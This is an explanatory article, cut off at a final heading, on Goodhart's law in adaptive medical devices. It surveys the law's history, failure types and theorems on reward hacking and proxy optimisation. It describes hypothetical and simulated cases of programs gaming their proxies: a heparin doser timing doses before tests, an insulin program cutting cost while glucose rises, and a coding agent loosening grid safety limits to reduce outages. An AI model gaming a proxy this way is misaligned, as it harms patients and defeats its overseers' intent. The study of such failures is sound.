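# Goodhart's law in adaptive systems: when a device optimises reported comfort or another proxy instead of the patient's good

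## What Goodhart's law says and why devices rely on proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people or machines start optimising for it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about the money supply, and others have since found the same pattern in school tests, police statistics and machine learning. It matters for medicine because some devices adjust their own settings. They have to rely on something they can measure, which is often not quite what the patient needs.

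An imaginary breathing machine treats sleep apnoea, a condition in which the throat repeatedly closes during sleep and cuts off the air. The machine blows air through a mask, and the pressure holds the throat open. Each morning the wearer rates the comfort of the airflow from 0 to 10, and a program tries a slightly different pressure the next night, keeping the changes that raise the rating. This wearer finds a strong flow of air unpleasant. In this example, with invented figures, the wearer gives a rating of 5 at a pressure of 12 units, and the throat closes 3 times an hour. At 9 units the rating is 7 with 10 closures an hour, and at 6 units it is 8 with 30. The program settles on 6 units, which raises the comfort rating by three points but lets the apnoea return.

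The *true objective* is what the device is meant to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is an open throat and the better health that comes with it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity used in its place, here the morning rating. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for settings or actions that raise the proxy. If the program can only choose between 11 and 12 units, it exerts little optimisation pressure and can do little damage. Given months of nights and the full range of the pump, it will find the bottom of the range, even though the patient and the morning question are the same.

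The machine is an *adaptive system*, meaning it changes its behaviour in response to measurements of its results. It also runs in a *closed loop*, meaning its output, the air pressure, affects the rating that sets its next output. A machine with a fixed pressure could collect the same ratings without doing harm with them, because they would not change the pressure.

### Where the law comes from

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. The Bank had asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates predict how much money people hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the answer in 1970 was yes, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971, since it implied that interest rates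 alone should keep money growth in check. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down, and lending and deposits grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

Goodhart puts much of the blame on the rule change, after which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. His critics blamed lax policy. But the relationship for narrow money held, and Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

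The footnote has several wordings. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original, in which any pattern that holds in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart meant pressure from someone using the pattern for control. His memoir has a blunter version, in which such a pattern "will collapse" when a government relies on it for control. The milder wording fits his own case better. Broad money had lost its link with incomes and interest rates, but its surge in 1972 and 1973 came before the surge in inflation, so it was still somewhat useful as a warning.

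The sentence most people quote today came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits Keith Hoskin with the 1996 paraphrase "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cites Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry from the open-science group FORRT, traces the familiar form to that paper: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

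Both later versions leave out Goodhart's word "pressure", and with it the idea that the damage depends on how much pressure is applied. The Spectator's City column *Lawgiver returns* (1986) had kept that idea ten years earlier. It explained that a statistic that is accurate when used for observation becomes inaccurate when used for control. It then joked that broad money would soon be "as good as gold" again, because the Chancellor had just set a target for it so ludicrous that nobody would take any notice.

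The American social scientist Donald Campbell developed a similar law from studying social programmes, and Manheim thinks he probably did so first. His 1976 paper, republished as Campbell (2011), makes two claims about any number that officials use for decisions. The more they use it, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence, which he admits is mostly anecdotal, includes a Soviet nail factory that made its largest nails when planners judged output by weight and its smallest when they judged it by number. The second claim is more worrying for a medical device, because the harm can go beyond misleading whoever reads the number to injuring the patient.

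Manheim contrasts Campbell, who saw participants exploiting a metric, with Goodhart, who saw an inference fail because the rules had changed. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the whole pattern can occur without intentions, so the exploitation Campbell described could occur in a breathing machine too. They draw on machine learning research, where programs that merely search for high scores have produced the pattern. On their account, the thing under selection must have more than one way of producing the proxy. A breathing machine does, since it can raise the comfort rating by treating the apnoea better or by blowing less. If better treatment were the only way to raise the rating, even an intensive search for higher ratings would not separate the rating from the patient's good. By "failure", John and colleagues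 mean a divergence between proxy and goal, which need not be total.

### Why a device needs a proxy

A device usually can't pursue the true objective directly, and one reason is that the outcome takes too long to appear. The breathing machine picks a new pressure every night, but any benefit to the wearer's heart may take years to show. Manheim lists this among the standard causes of bad metrics, where the outcome falls outside the period anyone can observe and nobody understands well how the intermediate measures relate to it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes the same point about academic journals, which have to decide whether to accept a study before they know whether it will replicate.

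A related difficulty is that some outcomes are rare. An epilepsy implant might treat a patient who has two seizures a month on one setting and would have one a month on a better setting. If seizures arrive at random, the implant would need about twelve months on each setting before the difference in counts reached twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Testing ten settings this way would take ten years. An engineer could compare settings in an afternoon by using a brain signal that varies by the minute, which makes the signal an attractive proxy.

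Devices also rely on proxies because better measurements take more resources. A night in a sleep laboratory gives a much fuller picture than a morning rating, but no clinic can offer one every night for the life of the machine. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* observes that whoever compiles a proxy has finite resources, which limits the information it can hold. A standardised test, for example, can include only so many questions. Designers also tend towards the wrong quantity when it is easier to measure. Manheim notes that in nutrition research, self-reported diet is easy to collect but inaccurate, while measuring what people actually eat, or the nutrients in their bodies, is harder but closer to what researchers want to know.

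No sensor measures pain or low mood as the patient feels it, so a device that treats either has to rely on what the patient reports or on a bodily sign that usually accompanies the feeling.

Two kinds of medical measure often serve as proxies. A *patient-reported outcome*, such as the morning comfort score, is a patient's own rating of a symptom, comfort or well-being, recorded without anyone else interpreting it. A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or physiological measure that a trial uses instead of directly measuring how patients feel, function or survive. The count of breathing pauses would be a surrogate endpoint if a trial used it to judge a treatment's effect on heart disease.

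A measure that worked well in trials may still be a poor target for a control loop. A trial typically uses its endpoint to compare a few treatments chosen beforehand, whereas an adaptive device measures the same quantity repeatedly and moves towards whatever improves it. *Validation*, which means showing that a measure tracks what it should, therefore has to match the use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, says more generally that designers should validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions that it will guide.

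### Three roles of comfort

Comfort is an awkward proxy because it is sometimes the goal of treatment. An implanted stimulator for chronic pain, for example, is meant to reduce pain, so it succeeds if the patient truly hurts less and it does no harm elsewhere.

In the breathing machine, comfort is one part of the goal. It has some value in itself, and a wearer who can't bear the mask will take it off and get no treatment. But the throat also has to stay open. A program that works only on comfort will sacrifice the rest of the goal wherever the two conflict, even when the ratings are accurate, as they were when the wearer was more comfortable at 6 units.

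In other cases, comfort is only a sign of the goal. A clinician who fits an artificial leg may take the absence of soreness as evidence that the socket is not damaging the skin. This is reasonable for most people, but a patient whose diabetes has dulled the nerves can have a comfortable socket and an ulcer. If the socket adjusts itself to maximise comfort and has a liner that can cool the skin, it may ease the soreness without reducing the load on the skin. The clinician can then learn very little about the skin from a good comfort rating, even in patients with healthy nerves.

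The risk from Goodhart's law is most direct when comfort is only part of a device's goal or a sign of it, because the patient can then be more comfortable but worse off. When comfort is the whole goal, the risk is narrower but remains, because the device acts on a rating, which is the patient's report from memory of comfort at some moment, on some scale. For example, if the pain stimulator collects its score at eight every morning, it could get high scores from a patient who always answers honestly by giving its strongest relief at half past seven and little in the afternoon.

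The roles can also shift within one patient. Pain after joint surgery should be relieved, but it is also a warning against putting weight on the joint too soon. Before the tuning starts, somebody has to make a clinical judgement about how much a comfort score should count in such a case.

### Poor measures and noisy measures

Goodhart's law concerns measures that were informative until someone optimised them, though people often invoke it for measures that were bad from the start. Campbell thinks school tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers are teaching normally for general competence. His example of how this changes is an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid for pupils' gains in test scores and taught the answers to items on the final test. Their pupils' scores were then a poor indicator of schooling, though the same test might have been a good one in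 an ordinary class.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines *reward hacking* for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial to increase a number called the reward. The definition has two conditions. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, meaning an existing way of acting, and the policy that optimises the proxy must do worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under the base policy, but the policy that hacks this proxy earns less true reward than typical human driving. The definition excludes proxies that never correlated with the true reward.

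The breathing machine could also pass the first test. Among patients on pressures that a clinic has prescribed, those whose throats stay open probably sleep better and may well give higher comfort ratings. A designer who saw that correlation would have some reason to trust comfort as a guide. But the correlation describes differences between patients on sensible settings, while the program exploits what happens when one patient's pressure changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V in some reference set of cases does not establish that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. That policy may still have the highest expected V, and the paper also warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse.

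Ordinary measurement noise is the other source of confusion. A wearer's rating may vary by a point from night to night for reasons unrelated to the machine. If the variation is random, averaging 25 nights on one setting cuts it to a fifth. But averaging doesn't correct for a wearer's sincere preference for too low a pressure, and it increases the program's statistical confidence in the wrong setting.

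The line between noise and Goodhart's law is less clear than this suggests, because Manheim and Garrabrant count selection on noise as one of their four kinds of Goodhart failure. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so picking the highest score partly selects for a positive error. If ten pressure settings are equally good for the patient and each is rated once, with an error whose standard deviation is one point, the highest rating will overstate its setting by about 1.5 points on average. With a hundred settings, the average excess is about 2.5 points. This exaggeration requires both noise and a search. This failure is also milder than the drift towards low pressure, because a high-scoring setting in this model is still, on average, at least as good as one picked at random. A second round of ratings would also expose the exaggeration, whereas the wearer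 at 6 units would give the same 8 again.

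## How optimising a proxy can lose the goal: the theory

When a device selects settings using noisy comfort reports, the noise makes a good setting look better than it is. A device can also choose a bad setting because the wearer sincerely likes a gentle airflow. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first failure regressional and the second extremal, and they describe two more classes, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in a medical device, sometimes several at once.

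### Regressional failure: selecting for luck

Suppose a pain stimulator has 100 settings and the patient rates each one once. Each rating equals the setting's real benefit plus an error. Benefit and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best-rated setting scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average.

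Benefit and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The best-rated setting therefore has an expected benefit of about 1.77, half its rating. This is still much better than the expected benefit of a random setting, which is 0. Someone who could see the benefits directly would pick a setting with an average benefit of 2.51, so choosing by the noisy ratings achieves about 71% of the possible gain.

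Searching more settings still helps the patient here. With 1,000 settings, the winning rating rises to about 4.58 and its expected benefit to about 2.29, although the rating also overstates the benefit by more. Better measurement helps too. If the patient rates each of the 100 settings four times and the program compares the averages, the winner's expected benefit rises from 1.77 to 2.24. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

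### Extremal failure: going too far

An extremal failure happens when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the stimulator can now raise its intensity, *s*, without limit. Comfort equals *s*, with no noise, and benefit equals *s* − *s*²/8. The second term might represent nerve damage that builds up without the patient feeling it.

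| Intensity | Comfort | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −2.5 |

Comfort and benefit rise together up to an intensity of 4. After that, each extra unit of comfort reduces the benefit to the patient, and beyond 8 the patient would be better off with the device switched off.

A clinic could easily miss this. If it tested intensities spread evenly between 0 and 2, it would find a correlation of more than 0.99 between comfort and benefit. A straight line through those results would predict a benefit of about 7.6 at an intensity of 10, where the true figure is −2.5. The line leaves out the curved term, which is small in the tested range but large at the intensities that optimisation reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version "model insufficiency".

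In their other version, a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes past some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The flow sensor in a breathing machine might also read too low when the mask leaks badly.

Averaging more ratings can't help here, so the clinic would have to measure benefit at the higher intensities or keep the device from using them.

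### Causal failure: breaking the link

In both examples so far, the device picks from options whose comfort and benefit are already fixed. In a causal failure, the device's intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an official who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the official builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind and the model no longer applies.

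A device can break the link between the goal and the measure by acting on something that lies between them. In an inflamed knee, the inflammation excites a nerve, whose activity produces the pain that the patient rates. A stimulator that blocks the nerve improves the rating without reducing the inflammation. The patient may be glad of the relief, but the rating no longer gives any information about the knee.

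A device can also change the measure directly. An implant that records a brain rhythm through one electrode and stimulates through another might find a setting whose current swamps the recording and makes the rhythm seem to vanish.

The link between a proxy and the goal can weaken even when the device does something good. For example, long sleep may improve both mood and concentration, so a clinic could use patients' mood ratings as a rough guide to their concentration. If a device gives every patient long sleep, both improve, but the remaining differences in mood have other causes, so the ratings become a much weaker guide. This doesn't harm the patients in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the program keeps optimising mood on the assumption that concentration will also improve.

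### Adversarial failure: other people's goals

The fourth kind requires another person with different aims. An insurer might pay for a breathing machine only if its log shows enough hours of use, so a wearer who can't bear the mask may leave the machine running on the bedside table. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding the snakes.

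Even without a bounty, a manufacturer that knows which figure hospitals will use to compare devices can tune its software to do well on that figure. A program that simply maximises the rating it receives has no such separate purpose, so most failures inside a single device probably belong to the other three classes.

### One pattern in brains, schools and devices

John and colleagues look for a single mechanism behind all these cases. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy tends to weaken its link with the goal, and they apply the idea to neuroscience, economics and ecology. Teachers whose schools need higher scores may teach to the test. Dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn which actions are worth repeating, can become a failed proxy in addiction, because a drug raises it without the usual benefit. A peacock's tail may advertise good health, but peahens who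 choose by the tail also favour any male that can grow a large one by other means.

This breadth makes it hard to say what counts as failure, since neither a brain chemical nor natural selection has goals in the ordinary sense. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, allows a more neutral description. It needs only a controller, a target that the controller acts on, and a signal that tells the controller about the target. The proxy fails when the controller's actions change the target so much that the signal no longer represents what the controller is supposed to regulate. If the target also adapts to the controller, it may be unclear which of them is in control. In addiction, the dopamine system may be working normally, but the result is a failure from the standpoint of the whole person, who has longer-term aims.

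Somebody has to decide whose standpoint defines a device's true objective before anyone can call a result a failure. A patient who prefers comfortable nights to a lower risk of heart disease may disagree with the clinic about what the breathing machine is for.

However, the control-theory description fits causal failures better than it fits the other kinds. In the example with benefit *s* − *s*²/8, the patient's body doesn't adapt to the device, and comfort tracks intensity perfectly. The device does harm by raising the intensity too far along a fixed benefit curve.

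### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy often goes wrong because it omits something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine is given a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase it. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the machine optimises, the total value of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

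As long as an attribute the proxy omits still uses some resources, the machine can raise the proxy by moving those resources to attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. They assume that the proxy always rises with each attribute it includes and that every attribute uses some of the shared resources.

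Their main theorem is that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any chosen level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Roughly, compactness means that nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without that utility falling.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a small example to examine when optimising a proxy does actual harm. Two goods, *x* and *y*, cannot fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The total value is *x* + *y*. In a breathing machine, *x* could be comfort and *y* the protection of the airway. A program that maximises *x* alone ends with about 4.25 units of comfort and no protection. This harms a patient who began with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but leaves a patient who began with 2 units of each,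 a total of 4, slightly better off.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The patient who began with 2 units of each escaped harm only because protection could not fall below 0. If protection could fall as low as −10, the same program would reach a total of about −5.7. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, though a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

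Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor, so maximising the proxy never reaches a best state. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the patient worse off than doing nothing.

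The best state in the example has about 3.32 units of each good, for a total of 6.64, which is about 2.4 more than the program that maximises comfort achieves. Measuring well enough to optimise the true objective would therefore be worthwhile if it used up no more than about 2.4 units. Under the comfort-maximising program, a patient who starts with 3 units of each good loses 1.75 units in total, while one who starts with 2 of each gains 0.25.

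A clinician can apply Actual Balance to a particular device by asking whether any amount of comfort could make up for the program driving some unmeasured attribute to its minimum. Comfort clearly could not make up for a blocked airway, but it may well make up for minimal battery life in a stimulator that recharges overnight.

Neth considers three ways to avoid losing the goal and finds difficulties with all of them. The first is to build no proxy and require only that a program's preferences be consistent with one another, as decision theory does. But a program can consistently pursue something harmful. The second is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can lead to the best state if it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least. But choosing those attributes requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure originally. The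 third is to stop optimising when the true objective starts to decline. That takes less information, but somebody still has to notice the decline, which may come late or have some other cause.

### Can any proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy could be safe no matter how hard a program optimises it. They work in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the true reward differs, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

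Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks cleaning a worse set of rooms above cleaning a better one, so it is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

With a richer set of policies, safe omissions like this disappear. Skalse and colleagues consider policy sets that contain an *open set*, which roughly means that the program can adjust the probabilities of its actions smoothly in every direction. They prove that the only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that rank all policies equally.

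The proof works because a policy's total reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two linear functions slope in the same direction, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other. Such an adjustment is still possible among policies that already do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, showing that the theorem fails if the policies differ along only a single line. The simplest case is a device with two programmes, since a proxy that tells them apart must rank them correctly or backwards. A stimulator with eight fixed programmes may therefore be easier to make safe than one that blends them freely. But the theorem only guarantees that some safe proxy exists,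 and the comfort rating may not be one.

The same paper extends the analysis to programs that plan with a model of their environment, as a device might plan with a simulated patient. Such a model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to how they rank in the real environment. This is again essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee against it in general. A device with a perfect reward could therefore still choose badly because its simulated patient is slightly wrong. The paper finds a partial remedy for designers who can tolerate small reversals, because a short enough planning horizon rules out larger ones.

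Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since the two policies that the proxy misranks might be ones that no training process would reach. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the optimised policy to do worse than the existing one, which is closer to what a patient would recognise as harm.

### Why progress turns into decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why a device might help at first and do harm later. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and all the possible policies together form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves through this shape in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this also raises the true reward, as long as that direction is less than 90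 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest. When training reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

In an invented example, a battery-powered knee wrap can treat the joint and warm the skin. Each unit of treatment or warmth adds one unit of comfort, but only treatment benefits the patient. A unit of treatment uses one unit of power, a unit of warmth uses half a unit, and the battery supplies 3 units. A program adjusts the wrap to increase comfort. It starts from zero and raises treatment and warmth equally, since both add the same comfort, until it reaches 2 units of each and has used all the power. It can then increase comfort only by replacing treatment with warmth, since the power for one unit of treatment can produce two units of warmth. It ends with 6 units of warmth and no treatment. Comfort has risen from 0 to 4 to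 6, while the benefit has gone from 0 to 2 and back to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are by generating thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the optimisation pressure increased. Declines were less likely when the angle between the true reward and the proxy was small. The percentage suggests that decline is neither rare nor inevitable, but it comes from random toy problems and so can't be used to estimate the risk in medical devices.

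Karwowski and colleagues also prove that a program can avoid the decline by stopping early, if its designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The program must stop once the gain in the proxy per unit of movement falls below a threshold, which is the sine of that limit times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For the knee wrap, the angle is 45 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1. Comfort rises at a rate of 1.41 before the battery limit and 0.45 after it, so the program stops with 2 units of treatment, the best point on its path. But if the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.25, and the program would continue until no treatment was left.

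This rule is pessimistic by design. It prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the knee wrap example, the rule would have stopped at 2 units of warmth when 6 were available, even if warmth had been the part that helped the patient.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the example with 100 noisy ratings, the errors followed a bell curve, so very large ones were extremely rare. Suppose instead that one setting in a hundred, on average, interferes with the sensor and adds a false 20 points to its score. The top-scoring setting is then usually one that interferes, and the expected benefit of choosing the top-scoring setting falls from 1.77 to about 0.77.

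El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the distribution of its error. In their basic model, the measure equals the goal plus an independent error, and they examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top options shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that optimising the measure continues to improve the goal for a long time.

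When the goal has an upper limit and the error instead follows a power law, under which enormous values are uncommon but far more frequent than under a bell curve, the goal improves at first, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the level that a random choice would give. Almost every option that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error. An option with little real benefit needs an even larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error required, the further the typical error exceeds it. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst options.

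El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from this. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Heavy tails can also help the patient. If exceptional benefits are more common than exceptional errors, most top-scoring settings really are exceptional. In the worst case El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the largest errors occur where the goal is worst. Selection can then drive the goal down without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

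A designer might try to prevent this by keeping the device close to a trusted way of acting, called a *reference policy*. Engineers who train chatbots on human ratings commonly do this by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the new policy departs from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty works if very large errors are rare enough and the errors are independent of true value. In that case, the true value can rise as far as the problem allows as the designer relaxes the penalty. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true value does not, some policies can score arbitrarily high on the proxy while staying arbitrarily close to the reference and being no better than it.

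These policies make a rare event more common. Suppose that a clinic's standard program for an implant produces a false reading of a million on one night in 10,000. A program that makes this happen on one night in 1,000 adds 900 to the average reading without helping the patient. The penalty is tiny because the new program still behaves like the standard one on almost every night.

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, programs that predict how people would rate a piece of text. The tails appeared to be light. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, and using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. They still doubt that errors are independent of true quality in practice, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why current training methods work.

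A comfort rating from 0 to 10 can't produce a reading of a million, and Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward prevents this type of catastrophe. A raw sensor signal lacks this protection unless the designer caps it. But a cap doesn't prevent an extremal failure. If the comfort scale in the stimulator example stopped at 10, a program could still reach 10 and leave the patient with a benefit of −2.5.

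### More capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how the danger grows with capability in programs that judge their actions purely by the outcome. A program that acts at random in a complex world achieves little and does little damage, but a highly capable program with an arbitrary goal can do much worse because it can bring about extreme outcomes that nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic when it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. In one example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software must reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them.

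Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe takes a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as each particular outcome becomes harder to attain, because the objective then has to cover many alternatives. Their formula gives about 2.3 million bits with invented values of 0.5 for the safety threshold, 0.01 for the performance of a program with an arbitrary goal, and one in a million for the chance of attaining the most attainable outcome. A patient who is asked "which of these two nights was more comfortable?" provides at most one bit per answer, so the patient would have to answer more than two million such questions.

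For a machine with a single pressure dial, however, the same formula gives between 2 and 3 bits if at least one outcome is almost always attainable, which is hardly an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other, but a clinician can learn a good deal about a patient's response to 10 units of pressure from the response to 9. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated.

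Their other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy under some limited degree of optimisation pressure does better than a program could with no information, however little information the designer can supply. For example, if the designer of the stimulator with benefit *s* − *s*²/8 caps the intensity at 4, maximising comfort gives the patient the best possible result without any change to the proxy. However, the designer cannot work out where to put the cap from the theorem alone.

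### What the theorems leave open about a device

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces exactly what developers intend, and that without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

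The argument is weaker for a simple medical device, because researchers could measure benefit at several intensities of the stimulator and find that it peaks near 4. Such testing quickly gets harder as the number of controls grows, because six dials with ten levels each allow a million combinations. Patients also differ. Someone twice as sensitive to the hidden side effect would have a benefit of *s* − *s*²/4, which peaks at 2 and returns to zero at 4, so a cap that is ideal for the average patient would give this patient no benefit.

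The theorems' conclusions depend on facts about the patient that the theorems cannot supply. To use the early-stopping rule, a designer has to know how far comfort can diverge from health, and can learn this only by measuring health in some other way. The results on heavy tails depend on the most extreme errors, which a short trial is least likely to record. Most of the models also assume that the true objective and its relation to the proxy stay fixed, but a patient may get used to a treatment or come to want something different. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, however, simulate a user whose preferences shift with what an algorithm offers.

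Most of these results also leave out time. Neth points out that the theorems about incomplete proxies describe where optimisation ends up in the long run, but not how fast it gets there. For a patient, the speed may matter as much as the outcome. A program that raises the stimulator's intensity by 0.1 a month would take more than three years to reach the peak at 4 and as long again to wipe out the benefit. One that raises it by 0.1 a night would do both in under three months.

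## Experiments on simulated patients

The benefit curves for the stimulator and the knee wrap were invented, so readers could see where comfort and benefit diverged. Nobody has that curve for a real patient, and measuring it would mean letting a device do harm. Researchers can get closer to a real case by simulating the patient on a computer. They define both a proxy reward, which the program is trained to increase, and a true reward, which it never receives. They can then train the program for as long as they like and check whether the true reward keeps rising with the proxy.

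Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, imagined a program that doses heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The aim is stable clotting over the long term, and the proxy is a laboratory test of clotting time. The program might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, so that the results look good but the patient's clotting is out of control between tests. They also imagined a ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen up in the short term but damages the lungs. They called such problems "merely theoretical in medicine", although researchers had already observed them in test environments for machine learning.

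Researchers have since used a simulated insulin pump more than any other medical task in these experiments. Its sensor takes a reading every five minutes, which makes the heparin trick difficult, but the pump fails in another way.

The programs in these experiments use reinforcement learning. After each action on the simulated patient, a program receives a reward. Over many simulated runs, a training procedure adjusts the program's policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The procedure doesn't specify the right dose, and the program has no information about what the reward is supposed to represent.

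### A simulated patient with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Their glucose climbs if they get too little insulin and can fall dangerously low if they get too much. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used insulin dosing to test for reward hacking in a patient simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

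The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor whose readings contain some error. Every five minutes the program receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and returns a single number, the next dose. The simulator then calculates how the dose and any food change the patient's glucose, computes the rewards and moves forward five minutes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a full run has 5,760 of these steps, or 20 days.

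The true reward is a standard health risk score calculated from the patient's glucose, negated so that higher is better. The proxy is the cost of treatment, also negated, which covers both insulin and hospital visits. Cost partly reflects health, because a patient in hospital is both ill and expensive to treat. But insulin costs money too, so a program can save a little on every dose while the patient's glucose drifts upwards. If the patient dies, every later reward is zero, so a program that only minimises cost would gain from the death unless the simulator also penalises it.

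Pan and colleagues discuss the task with the goal and the proxy reversed. In their account, the program looks after health but ignores the cost of treatment, and an insurer might well see ignoring the cost as the failure. The later papers all treat health as the goal, as does the rest of this section.

### More capable programs

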